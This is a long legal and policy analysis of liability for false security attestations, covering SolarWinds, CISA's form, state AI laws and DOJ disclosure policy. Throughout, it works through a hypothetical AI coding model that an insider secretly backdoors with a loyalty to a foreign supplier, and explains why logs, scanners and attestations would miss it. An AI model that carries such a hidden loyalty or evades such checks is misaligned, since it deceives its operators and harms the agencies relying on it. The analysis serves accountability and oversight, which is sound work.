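The last claim was about *disclosure controls*, the procedures for bringing important problems to the executives who decide what to tell investors. SolarWinds had a system for rating security incidents, and its staff had rated the two customer reports too low. Both reports turned out to be early signs of the hidden code, but the company's engineers had looked into them without finding the cause. Engelmayer held that two mistakes did not show that the system itself was deficient. Staff who notice a model behaving oddly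 could misjudge it just as easily, and this part of the opinion suggests that securities law will rarely punish a company for such an honest mistake.

### The certifications Brown signed

The chief executive who certifies a public company's periodic reports cannot check every department, so many companies ask managers to sign *sub-certifications*, internal statements that the controls or facts in their own area are sound. Brown signed several about SolarWinds' security controls. According to American Banker's *SEC settles with SolarWinds and its CISO over 2020 breach*, the SEC's allegations depended on its claim that he had privately expressed concerns about the company's cybersecurity. Such concerns would be hard to reconcile with the sub-certifications he signed.

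The SEC used the sub-certifications to connect Brown to filings he had not signed. It said that executives had relied on them and that Brown had aided and abetted the company's violations by providing them. But a person cannot aid a violation that did not occur, so once Engelmayer had dismissed the claims about the filings and the accounting controls, the sub-certifications had little bearing on the case. The court never decided the legal consequences for a manager who signs a false one.

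That gap matters because a sub-certification may be the only formal statement an implanter signs. Suppose a technical lead who has planted a loyalty certifies that nobody has tampered with the model, and the chief executive honestly repeats this in the annual report. The SEC would have trouble proving that the lead aided a fraud by the chief executive, because the chief executive did not commit one. It could instead use section 20(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which forbids doing through another person what would be illegal to do directly. The SEC has seldom used this provision, which resembles the criminal rule on innocent intermediaries.

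### What the evidence showed

After the July 2024 ruling, the two sides exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. In April 2025 SolarWinds and Brown asked for *summary judgment*, a decision without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not really in dispute. They relied heavily on facts the SEC had agreed to in a joint statement.

The defendants said the SEC had conceded its case, writing that the agency "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies" (MLex, *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack*, 2025). They called what was left of the suit a "face-saving exercise" (Perera, *SolarWinds Seeks Final Win Over SEC's 'Face-Saving' Case*, 2025).

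Tannenbaum and colleagues, who did not represent either side, describe the concession more cautiously. They say the SEC acknowledged that SolarWinds had used the NIST framework, assigned access by role, enforced password complexity and tested its software for vulnerabilities. This doesn't prove that every sentence of the Security Statement was accurate, since a company can enforce strong passwords on most of its systems and miss one server.

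But the SEC had made it hard to argue about one server, because it had said in its amended complaint that this was "not a case about isolated failures" and had described the deficiencies as pervasive and systemic. Because it had agreed that the company generally did what it said, the SEC had to show that the exceptions were numerous enough to make the public claims false.

The SEC replied in June that a jury should decide the case. It argued that SolarWinds had hidden "pervasively poor cybersecurity practices" (Corso, 2025, *SEC Calls For Trial In SolarWinds Data Breach Suit*). It also challenged Brown's explanation of his own warnings, saying that jurors should decide whether to believe a defendant who dismisses his incriminating words as "hyperbole" (filing quoted in MLex, 2025, *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment*).

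Both sides had a point about those warnings. Security staff compete for money and attention, so they are likely to dwell on what could go wrong when they ask for a bigger budget. "Very vulnerable" may have been a sales pitch, or it may have been Brown's honest opinion, which he then had good reason to play down. Jurors would have had to choose between these readings, and the phrase gives no detail about which passwords were weak or how many people had too much access.

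One of the SEC's witnesses, a self-described whistleblower, seems to have done badly. He had publicly accused SolarWinds of ignoring his warnings. Sean Berkowitz, a lawyer for both defendants, described questioning him in *Litigators of the (Past) Week* (Todd, 2025). Berkowitz asked whether he lacked the information to support his allegations, and the witness answered, "This is becoming very apparent, yes." Berkowitz is not a neutral source, but the quotation is damaging.

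Even with better evidence of poor security, the SEC would have had to show that Brown deceived investors, or at least misled them carelessly. Morrison Foerster considers this particularly hard to prove, because the company wrote the page for customers at a time when it had no public investors. The SEC could answer that the page stayed online after the share sale, when investors could read it.

### A settlement that became a dismissal

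On 2 July 2025 the parties told Engelmayer they had reached a settlement in principle. He had planned to hear arguments on summary judgment on 22 July, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach* (2025). Instead he paused the case and gave the parties until 12 September to finish the paperwork, which the SEC's commissioners would then have to approve.

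The settlement never appeared, and on 20 November the parties instead filed an agreement to end the case, the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025). It dismisses the claims *with prejudice*, so the SEC cannot sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the conduct alleged in the amended complaint. Neither side pays the other's costs. SolarWinds and Brown give up any right to recover their legal fees from the government or to sue the SEC or its staff over the case.

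The stipulation imposes no fine or ban and contains no admission by Brown or the company. The SEC does not concede in it that its allegations were wrong. To explain the dismissal, the SEC recites the history of the case and says it believes dismissal is appropriate "in the exercise of its discretion". It adds that the decision "does not necessarily reflect" its position on any other case. Password Protected's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the document does not explain what changed after July.

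No court decided whether the SEC's allegations about passwords and access were true, so no judge cleared Brown of them or found the Security Statement false. In 2024 Engelmayer held only that the allegations would amount to fraud if the SEC could prove them, and the case ended before he ruled on the evidence.

Serrin Turner, another of the defence lawyers, thinks that the SEC dropped the case because its allegations no longer matched the facts it had conceded. Tannenbaum and colleagues put more weight on politics. The SEC had new leadership after the change of administration and had announced that it would focus on plainly fraudulent cybersecurity disclosures. The two explanations are compatible, since an agency that wants to bring fewer cases of this kind will probably drop the weak ones first.

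The dismissal protects Brown more than it protects other executives. A future SEC could bring a similar case against someone else and cite the part of the 2024 opinion that favours the agency. Shareholders can also sue. In 2022 SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a class action that had also named Brown as a defendant. Since December 2023 public companies have had to report material cyber incidents promptly and describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk, which gives the SEC and shareholders more statements to challenge.

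### Does using candid warnings as evidence discourage them?

Many security professionals objected more to the SEC's choice of evidence than to its view of passwords. Turner told Todd that the agency had sifted through the daily messages of IT staff and treated discussions of risk as admissions of fraud. A security team's job is to find weaknesses and describe them bluntly. If a regulator can later quote those descriptions in a fraud complaint, staff may soften them or report weaknesses by phone. The company would then be less likely to fix the problems, and everyone who relies on its products would be worse off.

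This worry was widespread. CISOs and industry bodies supported the motion to dismiss in the *Brief of Chief Information Security Officers and Cybersecurity Organizations as Amicus Curiae* (2024). American Banker counted 30 current and former CISOs who intervened, some from banks and insurers. After the dismissal, SolarWinds said it hoped the decision would ease the "chilling effect" on security chiefs, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses* (2025).

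The SEC's answer was that it had sued over what the defendants told the public. In announcing the case, its head of enforcement accused them of "a campaign to paint a false picture" of the company's controls. On this view, Brown could have criticized the company's security internally, however often or harshly, without any legal risk, as long as the company did not tell outsiders its security was good. Internal documents are also the usual evidence of fraud. An accountant who emails a colleague that the profits are invented cannot expect the email to stay out of court, and it is not obvious why a security chief's emails should be treated differently.

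Engelmayer's opinion supports the SEC on this point. He let the SEC rely on internal assessments that contradicted a specific public claim, but equally grim assessments were not enough to sustain its case where the company had spoken vaguely or given a fair general warning. An executive who reads the opinion carefully would revise the claims on the company's website rather than change the security team's reports.

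Most people would probably not draw that lesson, however, because the harm to Brown came well before any verdict. 

Turner says that Brown had a heart attack on the day he learned of the charges. Brown then spent two years as a defendant, although SolarWinds paid his legal costs. A blunt presentation can help start a case like this even if it would never have won one. The person writing it cannot know in advance what the company's website will say about the same subject.

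Some companies have responded by having lawyers supervise what security staff write. Turner, who has helped to set up such arrangements, thinks some supervision is sensible but warns that too much would itself discourage candour. That could be serious at an AI developer, where an engineer's note that a model behaves strangely around one foreign supplier may be the only early sign of a secret loyalty. A lawyer who shortened the note to "some anomalous outputs" would remove the reference to the supplier, which is what made it useful.

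It is unclear whether the case has made security staff write less. Turner told Todd that the case made them afraid a regulator could take anything they said at work out of context and use it against them personally. But Turner represented the defendants, and a frightened CISO might either keep quiet or document every warning in self-defence. Comparing companies' internal reports from before and after October 2023 would give better evidence, but few companies would want to hand them over.

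### When a hidden loyalty misleads investors

Securities law prohibits misleading investors in connection with buying or selling securities, but not building a secret loyalty into a model. In the $40 million sale, the security chief told an agency that no undisclosed party could steer the model. The SEC would need to find another statement if that answer stayed in the agency's files, because investors never saw it. But if the company put the same sentence on its website, the SEC could use Engelmayer's reasoning to argue that it reached investors as well as customers.

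In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but a half-truth can. Some courts have treated a warning as misleading when it presents something that has already happened only as a possibility. An example would be an annual report warning that an insider "could" tamper with the company's models when the chief executive who certifies the report has already done so. Engelmayer was more forgiving of SolarWinds' warnings, but SolarWinds did not yet know what had happened to Orion.

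The law therefore covers the five kinds of implanter very unevenly. A chief executive with outside shareholders is the most exposed, even if the company is private, because the fraud rules also cover private sales of shares. An owner who has never raised money from anyone else has no investors to mislead. A government official who orders a loyalty normally says nothing to investors.

For a signer, the main difference from criminal law is the state of mind that must be proved. A security chief who hears a credible report of tampering, ignores it and then assures investors that the model is clean may be reckless enough to be liable in an SEC case, even if prosecutors could not prove conscious avoidance. A signer whom an engineer has thoroughly deceived is not liable under either standard.

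The engineer is harder to hold liable because the SEC would have to show that the engineer took part in deceiving investors, and an infiltrator may never have thought about investors. Similarly, in the Orion case, the SEC spent two years suing over what SolarWinds had said about its passwords and did not sue the people who had planted the code.

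## Signed attestations about software and AI models

The Orion attack also led the federal government to ask software companies for signed promises about how they build their products. In May 2021, five months after SolarWinds disclosed the attack, President Biden issued an executive order directing NIST to describe secure ways of developing software and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make agencies follow NIST's advice. From 2024, a company generally had to sign a federal form before an agency could use its software. OMB dropped that requirement in January 2026.

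California nearly required a similar signature from AI developers, and a signer who lied could have been prosecuted for perjury. California and New York later passed laws that penalise the company for false statements but do not require any officer to sign.

### What the federal form asked

Shalanda Young, then OMB's director, turned the executive order into a rule for agencies. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) required them to obtain an attestation from the producer of any outside software written or substantially revised after 14 September 2022. The rule covered cloud services, so it would have covered an AI model that an agency bought and used over the internet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a standard form and released it on 11 March 2024, according to its *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*.

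CISA twice changed its rules on who could sign the attestation form. An early draft let the chief executive nominate an employee to sign, but Federal News Network reported that the draft of late 2023 allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the final version let the chief executive delegate again. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) required the substitute to be an employee with authority to bind the company. A chief executive could therefore pass the legal risk of signing to a colleague. If the company attached an approved outside firm's assessment, nobody at the company had to sign.

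The signer attested that the company consistently did four things:

- It developed software in secure environments. This meant separating those environments, logging and auditing access to them, requiring multi-factor authentication, limiting risky software inside them, encrypting sensitive data such as passwords, and monitoring for and responding to security incidents.
- It made a good-faith effort to keep its source code trustworthy, using automated tools or something comparable.
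- It kept records of where its own code and any third-party components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checked for security vulnerabilities before each release, had a process for fixing them, and accepted reports of flaws from outsiders.

Most of these promises had a qualifier, and the signer made all of them only "to the best of my knowledge". Such a phrase may protect both an honest signer and anyone who deceived the signer.

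The form's attestation also covered future versions of the product, and the signer promised that the company would tell agencies if it stopped following the practices. This promise might create the specific duty to disclose that a concealment charge requires. For example, a manager who hid from an agency that the company had stopped logging access would be hiding something the company had promised in writing to report. However, a court might not treat a promise on a form as a legal requirement.

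A company vouched for its own code, but for third-party code it attested only that it took certain steps to reduce the risk. Young (2023), in *Update to Memorandum M-22-18, Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*, explained that the producer of the finished product was best placed to ensure its security, so agencies did not need attestations from the makers of its components. Agencies also did not need them for software that anyone could obtain for free.

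Both exceptions would leave large gaps for AI. Many products sold to the government run on a model that another company trained. If a vendor built a coding assistant on such a model, the vendor would sign the form, but the model's developer would probably sign nothing, even though the developer's staff are the people who could implant a loyalty in the model. An agency that downloaded a free open-weight model would receive no attestation.

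The form warned that wilfully giving false or misleading information might violate section 1001, the federal false-statement law. This warning made it harder for signers to claim they did not know that lying on the form was illegal. The General Services Administration's version, *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), carried the same warning.

### A plan to check the answers

Nobody in the government routinely checked whether the attestations were true. On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed a second executive order that would have changed this. The Federal Register's *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) explains that some vendors had committed to secure practices and then failed to fix well-known flaws in their products.

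Under the order, procurement officials would first write contract terms requiring vendors to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting records and a list of their civilian agency customers. CISA would check that every attestation was complete and test a sample against the records. If the records did not support an attestation, CISA would notify the vendor and the agency, and the vendor could respond. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would publish the results with the vendor's name, and the order encouraged the director to refer attestations that failed to the Attorney General.

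Lawyers at King & Spalding took the order's mention of the Attorney General to mean that companies could face lawsuits, including under the False Claims Act. The order did not mention the people who signed the attestations, but a referral would have given prosecutors a statement signed by a named person and records that contradicted it, which is much of what they needed against Hillmer.

None of this took effect. On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an order that deleted the whole subsection (Federal Register, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*, 2025). In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House objected to "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and argued that agencies were better placed to make technical decisions because they could weigh them against their budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National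 Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), earlier administrations had tried to concentrate responsibility for cybersecurity in the federal government, while the June order moved some of it to industry and eliminated some.

The form itself remained in place for another seven months. As Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes, Trump had cancelled the plans to build on the attestation requirement but kept the 2021 order behind it.

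### Why OMB dropped the mandate

OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its new director, Vought (2026), repeated the criticism in the fact sheet. He also argued that the old policy had distracted agencies from designing requirements that suited their own needs and had ignored the danger of insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and have a policy for judging the security of both. They may still ask for the form.

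Days earlier, OMB official Nick Polk had promised "a pretty big step to remove some very burdensome compliance requirements", according to MeriTalk. The form's burden is disputed. CISA estimated that it took three hours and 20 minutes to complete. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was still a lot of paperwork for companies with many products, because agencies asked follow-up questions and sometimes wanted attestations for products the companies had stopped supporting long ago.

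The software industry was divided over the repeal. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed it but worried that each agency would set its own rules. SAFECode, an industry body that promotes secure development, had not found the form especially burdensome and had mainly complained that it covered too few of NIST's practices. A company with a mature security programme would already be doing what the form required, and one signed form had been enough for every agency.

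Some critics thought the form had only produced paperwork. In *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, a collection of comments from security companies, David Brumley of Bugcrowd called for hired testers to carry out real attacks on software. Kevin Greene of BeyondTrust blamed poor software security on the lack of verifiable attestation and enforceable liability, but he complained that the policy had put "a liability target squarely on software producers" before anyone had shown that the required practices worked.

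James Lewis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that the "real burden" of the form was vendors' fear of liability for misrepresenting their security, not the hours spent on it. Nicholas Leiserson, who worked on the policy in the Biden White House, defended the form on the grounds that it made claims against vendors easier to bring. If Lewis is right, companies took the signature seriously even though nobody was checking. But Lewis opposed the repeal, and neither he nor Leiserson pointed to a case in which the form had been used against anyone. The later section on deterrence covers experiments on whether signing makes people more honest.

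### Which agencies still ask

The General Services Administration no longer requires attestations under its own policy. Koses cancelled the policy in *Streamlining and Canceling Acquisition Policies, Procedures, Provisions, and Clauses* because OMB had withdrawn the memorandum it was based on. The paperwork approval for the agency's version of the form runs until 31 March 2027, but this approval allows officials to use the form without requiring them to.

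The evidence that other agencies still require the attestation is weak. In February 2026 the Department of Transportation's vendor page, *Secure Software Development Attestation Form*, still listed an address for completed forms. But it referred only to the old memoranda, so the department may simply not have updated the page.

Lawyers expected many agencies to keep asking for the attestation form, at least for a while. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that some agencies had already written their own versions. It advises vendors to read these closely, since a company that can truthfully sign CISA's version may not be able to sign another. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, also expected the form to remain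 in use in the short term. A proposed rule to put software attestations into federal contracts has been open since 2023, but Davis Wright Tremaine doubted in February 2026 that it would go ahead.

A vendor that does sign is in the same legal position as before, because section 1001 also covers voluntary statements.

### A truthful form and a disloyal model

Suppose the agency buying the $40 million coding model had relied on CISA's form instead of asking whether an undisclosed party could steer the model. The engineer implanted the loyalty by adding a dataset to an ordinary training run, so the vendor could still have truthfully attested to every practice on the form.

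The company's security controls do not detect the loyalty that an authorised engineer is putting into the model's weights. The engineer works in the correct development environment and logs in with a physical key, as the rules require, so the access logs show only an authorised employee doing authorised work. Encrypted passwords and intrusion alerts help stop thieves, but the engineer has not stolen anything. The automated tools miss the loyalty because they scan source code, not weights. The company's process for fixing vulnerabilities does not address the loyalty either, because the company has not found it.

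The promise about record-keeping comes closest to addressing the problem. A company that knows where each training dataset came from might notice one that nobody can explain. But the form refers to "internal code and third-party components", and it is unclear whether a dataset made by the company's own engineer counts as either. Even if it does, the company would only have to keep records as far as feasible, and the engineer could falsify the entry.

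Biden's second order acknowledged that secure development practices were not enough to stop a determined foreign state, and asked NIST for guidance on the security of the software itself. CISA planned to check the attestations against records of the company's practices, so a company that followed the practices would have passed even if its model was disloyal.

The form could still expose an implanter to liability if the work required breaking a control. A chief executive might order staff to turn off logging while a trusted engineer trains the loyalty, and then sign that the company consistently logs access, which the company's own records could prove false. A security chief who blocked the investigation of a credible tampering report would have a similar problem with the promise to respond to suspected incidents. But the word "consistent" leaves room for argument because, as in the SolarWinds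 case, an isolated exception, such as one night without logs, may not make a statement about general practice false.

OMB's decision lets agencies ask vendors better questions about AI. An agency could require a vendor to list every dataset used in the later stages of training and name the person who approved each one. It could also ask for the signature of whoever runs that training, who knows far more about it than the chief executive does. But designing these requirements takes expertise. Allan Friedman, who worked on software transparency at CISA, defended the common form because some agencies lack the resources to design their own approach. Those agencies may now ask for less than before, or for nothing.

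### Penalties without a prosecutor

An agency that discovers a false certified statement can sometimes seek a penalty itself. Congress created this power in 1986, but agencies seldom used it. In December 2024 Congress renamed the law the Administrative False Claims Act and strengthened it, partly by raising the largest claim an agency can pursue from $150,000 to $1 million.

The Act covers false written statements as well as false claims for payment. The statement must be connected with a federal contract, bid, grant, loan or benefit, and it must misstate a material fact or omit one that the person had a duty to include. It must include an express certification that its contents are truthful and accurate. The agency has to show that the person knew or had reason to know the statement was false, which the Act defines as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The agency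 does not have to prove intent to defraud.

The Act applies to any "person", including an individual, who makes a false statement or causes someone else to make it. A signer who heard about missing logs and signed anyway could therefore be liable for recklessness, although prosecutors could not charge the signer with a crime. An engineer who lied in the compliance questionnaire could be liable for causing the company's false answer, but an honest signer whom the engineer deceived would not be liable.

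It is less clear whether CISA's form meets the certification requirement. The signer attests "to the best of my knowledge" that the company follows certain practices, but does not separately certify that the contents of the form are true and accurate. A lawyer for the signer could argue that the form therefore falls short of the requirement. An agency that writes its own form can prevent this argument by adding one sentence above the signature that certifies the contents as true and accurate.

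Before a hearing, the agency's investigators, usually its inspector general, must refer the case to a second agency official, and the Justice Department must approve it. An administrative judge or similar officer then decides the case, and a defendant who loses can ask a federal court to review the decision. The maximum penalty per false statement is $5,000, or a little over $14,000 after adjustment for inflation. It will not rise this year because OMB cancelled the 2026 adjustment in April, according to the White House list of OMB memoranda. For false claims, the agency can also recover up to twice the amount involved.

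An invoice for the $40 million model would far exceed the limit for claims. The limit does not seem to apply to the separate penalty for a false statement, so the agency could still seek that penalty from the signer. But $14,000 is a small sum for a senior employee of an AI company, who would probably worry more about debarment from government work.

The Act may also violate the constitutional right to a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right barred the SEC from imposing fines for securities fraud in its own hearings. Someone accused of lying to a procurement agency could make much the same argument. The government might answer that it is protecting its own money, which could bring the case within an exception the Court left open.

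### California's perjury clause

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to developers of the largest AI models and was meant to prevent disasters such as a biological weapons attack or a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. Two provisions of the original version required statements under penalty of perjury.

A developer could avoid most of the bill's requirements by determining that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. It then had to send a new state agency a certification, under penalty of perjury, explaining the basis for that conclusion. A developer that made no such determination had to certify each year, also under penalty of perjury, that it was complying with the bill, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the certification.

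Perjury is a felony in California, with a sentence of two, three or four years. The prosecution must prove that the person wilfully stated something material that they knew to be false.

Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, organised an opposition letter arguing that software developers could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their products. Wiener replied that an honest mistake is not perjury, and that nobody would go to prison for failing to predict a harm. Californians already sign tax returns under penalty of perjury, and the state does not jail people for arithmetic mistakes.

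Wiener had the better reading of the bill, but the opponents' worry had some basis. A certification about what a model might be able to do is partly a prediction, and experts disagree about such predictions. California's perjury law also treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as equivalent to one they know to be false. An honest belief is a defence, but a cautious executive might not want to depend on a jury accepting it. The bill reduced this risk by asking developers to explain the basis for their conclusion, because a company can much more easily be truthful about which tests it ran than about what a model will never do.

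Wiener removed the perjury clause and the new agency in August 2024, in amendments meant to answer the industry's criticisms. He said that opponents had misrepresented the clause and that civil penalties would still deter people from lying to the government. The bill still required an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, but it no longer attached a criminal penalty to a false statement. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, he objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them.

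Requiring the chief technology officer to sign was unusual. A chief technology officer may direct the people who train the model, or at least have the authority to inspect their work, while CISA's form let the chief executive pick any employee who could bind the company. The clause would have been more useful against a chief technology officer who implanted a loyalty in the model and then certified that the company had followed its safeguards against tampering than against a lower-ranking engineer, who would not have signed. California also punishes people who procure perjury, but generally only if the signer knows the statement is false, which a deceived chief technology officer would not.

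### False statements under the newer state laws

Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, but no officer has to sign or certify it.

SB 53 prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. Because the prohibition covers misleading statements as well as false ones, it would cover the kind of half-truth at issue in *Thompson*. But it does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

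The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can seek it, and only from a large developer, which must have $500 million in revenue. If a security chief writes a false sentence in the framework, the company is therefore liable for the fine, not the security chief.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised modification, including by people inside the company. Those people could include an insider who might implant a secret loyalty. Suppose a developer writes that two people approve every change to the weights, but its executives know that senior staff routinely skip the second approval. The state can fine the company for that false statement. If the executives believed the statement because an engineer had forged the approvals, the good-faith exception would probably protect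 the company, and SB 53 has no penalty for the engineer.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in the documents the law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The state's Attorney General can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

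Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditors will have to rely partly on what the developer's staff tell them, so an engineer who is hiding a loyalty would have to deceive them as well as the compliance team. This creates another chance of catching the engineer in a specific lie.

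State law may increase executives' personal risk indirectly, because it makes companies publish detailed claims they might otherwise have kept vague or private. If an executive approves a sentence in a published framework knowing it is false, the SEC could sue that executive for misleading investors, even though California could fine only the company.

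## When the Justice Department charges people as well as companies

California and New York can fine an AI developer for a false safety statement, but not the person who wrote it. Federal prosecutors can charge the developer, the person or both. Because the company usually holds much of the evidence against the person, the Justice Department encourages companies to share it. A company that tells prosecutors what it knows about its own people can get a smaller fine or a *declination*, which is a decision not to charge the company, though prosecutors can still charge the people involved.

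For a long time, the Justice Department had few formal rules outside antitrust cases for companies that came forward. These companies relied on principles in memos by successive Deputy Attorneys General, the Department's second-ranking officials (White & Case, 2026).

### What companies had to reveal about their own people

Sally Yates, deputy attorney general under President Obama, wrote the best-known of these memos in September 2015. Critics had accused the Department of letting companies take the blame while individuals went free, and its earlier efforts to focus on individuals had achieved little, according to Mintz's *DOJ Issues Memo Directing Prosecutors to Focus on Individual Accountability* (2015). Yates's *Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing* (2015) told prosecutors to give a company no credit for cooperating unless it identified everyone involved in the misconduct,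 whatever their rank, and supplied all the relevant facts about them. A company that chose not to find out those facts would get no credit either. The same rule applied to civil cases, including those under the False Claims Act.

Yates acknowledged that cases against executives are hard to prove. Many people share decisions in a large company, and its leaders may have little contact with the work where the crime took place. Investigators may have to reconstruct what each person knew from millions of documents. Yates wanted them to pursue individuals from the start, partly because junior employees might then give evidence against their superiors. Except in extraordinary circumstances, a settlement with the company could not protect any individual. Prosecutors who decided not to charge a culpable employee had to record their reasons and get a senior official's approval.

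Rod Rosenstein, Yates's successor under President Trump, relaxed the rule in 2018. He said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Delivers Remarks* that a company now had to identify only the people "substantially involved" in the crime or responsible for it. If prosecutors believed that the routine work of many employees was part of a scheme, naming them all could delay a case for little benefit. Rosenstein admitted that prosecutors had not always enforced the Yates rule strictly, because doing so would have blocked settlements.

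The narrower rule would still have covered an engineer who implanted a secret loyalty. But a company could probably have left out a colleague who approved the engineer's dataset without opening it, even though that colleague might be the best witness to what the engineer said about it.

Rosenstein loosened the civil rules further. Government lawyers could give a company partial credit even if it did not identify every junior wrongdoer. They could also release some individuals from liability and consider a person's ability to pay when deciding whether to sue. A company that hid wrongdoing by its senior managers or directors still got no credit.

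In October 2021 Lisa Monaco, Deputy Attorney General under President Biden, restored the requirement that companies in criminal cases identify everyone involved in the misconduct, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Announces Major Policy Changes*. A year later she also required companies to produce evidence about individuals promptly and give it priority, or risk losing cooperation credit. In *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies*, Monaco (2022) warned that when companies disclose late, evidence disappears and the time limit for charging individuals can expire. Prosecutors had to try to finish investigating individuals before or when they settled with the company. If they could not, they needed a written plan for the remaining work and a supervisor's approval.

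In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which brought the case against Danielle Hillmer, set out what it expected from companies. Under its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, a company must disclose the facts about everyone involved, inside or outside the company, "regardless of their position, status, or seniority". It must say where each fact came from and volunteer relevant evidence that prosecutors have not asked for. It must also make employees available for interviews, although they keep their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The company can keep its communications with its lawyers confidential.

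### The department-wide policy of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy for all criminal cases against companies except antitrust cases. According to Covington, it closely follows the Criminal Division's policy. The Department's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* describes three ways a case can end.

The best result for a company is a declination. To get one, it must voluntarily disclose the misconduct to the Department's criminal prosecutors, cooperate fully, and fix the problem promptly. There must also be no aggravating circumstances. The company pays no fine, but it must give up what it gained from the misconduct and compensate the victims. The Department publishes every declination, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026).

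A company that cooperates and fixes the problem may still fail to qualify for a declination, either because its good-faith disclosure did not count as voluntary or because there were aggravating circumstances. It will usually get a non-prosecution agreement instead, under which the Department brings no charge as long as the company meets the terms. The agreement lasts less than three years and does not require an outside monitor. The fine is 50 to 75% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines. If that range started at $20 million, the company would pay between $5 million and $10 million. Under the May 2025 policy the reduction was always 75%, so it would have paid $5 million.

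In all other cases, prosecutors decide what form the settlement takes, how long it lasts and whether to require a monitor. They cannot reduce the fine by more than 50%, according to A&O Shearman's *U.S. DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*.

The aggravating circumstances are the seriousness of the offence, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was within the company, the severity of the harm, and previous offences. Prosecutors may still recommend a declination after weighing these against the company's disclosure, cooperation and remedies. Covington notes that the National Security Division's old policy also listed the involvement of senior management and the threat to national security. The new policy lists neither, but prosecutors could treat both as part of the seriousness of the offence. A company whose chief executive had made a model loyal to a foreign government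 could not be confident of a declination, so its board would have less reason to report the misconduct.

The Criminal Division considers a disclosure voluntary only if the Department does not already know of the misconduct and is not about to find out. The company must also come forward reasonably soon after learning of the misconduct. Telling only the customer agency will generally not qualify under the March policy, although prosecutors can make an exception for a company that acted in good faith.

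The March policy offers nothing to individuals, so an engineer who helped build a secret loyalty cannot earn a declination under it by confessing first. By contrast, the Antitrust Division has had a separate leniency policy for individuals since 1994, as White & Case notes.

### When a lone engineer is responsible

Suppose that six months after the $40 million sale, someone at the developer finds an unexplained dataset, and tests show that the coding model secretly favours a foreign supplier. The access logs and the false questionnaire point to one engineer.

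The policy suits this case because the company's leaders have no reason to protect the engineer. The Criminal Division encourages a company to come forward even before finishing its own investigation. Prosecutors can then ask it to delay interviewing the engineer, who might otherwise learn of the investigation and destroy evidence. The company hands over the logs, the messages and the questionnaire, works out how the engineer got past its controls, and dismisses the engineer. It may well receive a declination, while prosecutors charge the engineer with causing the company's false statement.

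But the company may have little need for a declination. It gave its original answer honestly, and it may not be criminally responsible for an engineer who worked against it. Disclosure could also drive away its customers, so the company might prefer to replace the model quietly. The best evidence against the engineer might then disappear with the model.

A stronger reason to disclose is that the company's leaders now know about the loyalty. Any of them who tells the agency again that no undisclosed party can steer the model is knowingly lying. A cover-up could therefore make criminals of executives who did nothing wrong when the company sold the model.

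The policy may also discourage the people best placed to notice the problem from reporting it. The Criminal Division expects a company to discipline those who took part in the misconduct and, where appropriate, those who supervised the area in which it happened. A team leader who notices a strange dataset might worry that reporting it will get them punished. The rule makes sense for supervisors who ignored obvious warnings, but much less for those who were deceived and then reported the problem. A company that wants early reports would have to make that distinction clear in advance.

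### What Accenture disclosed

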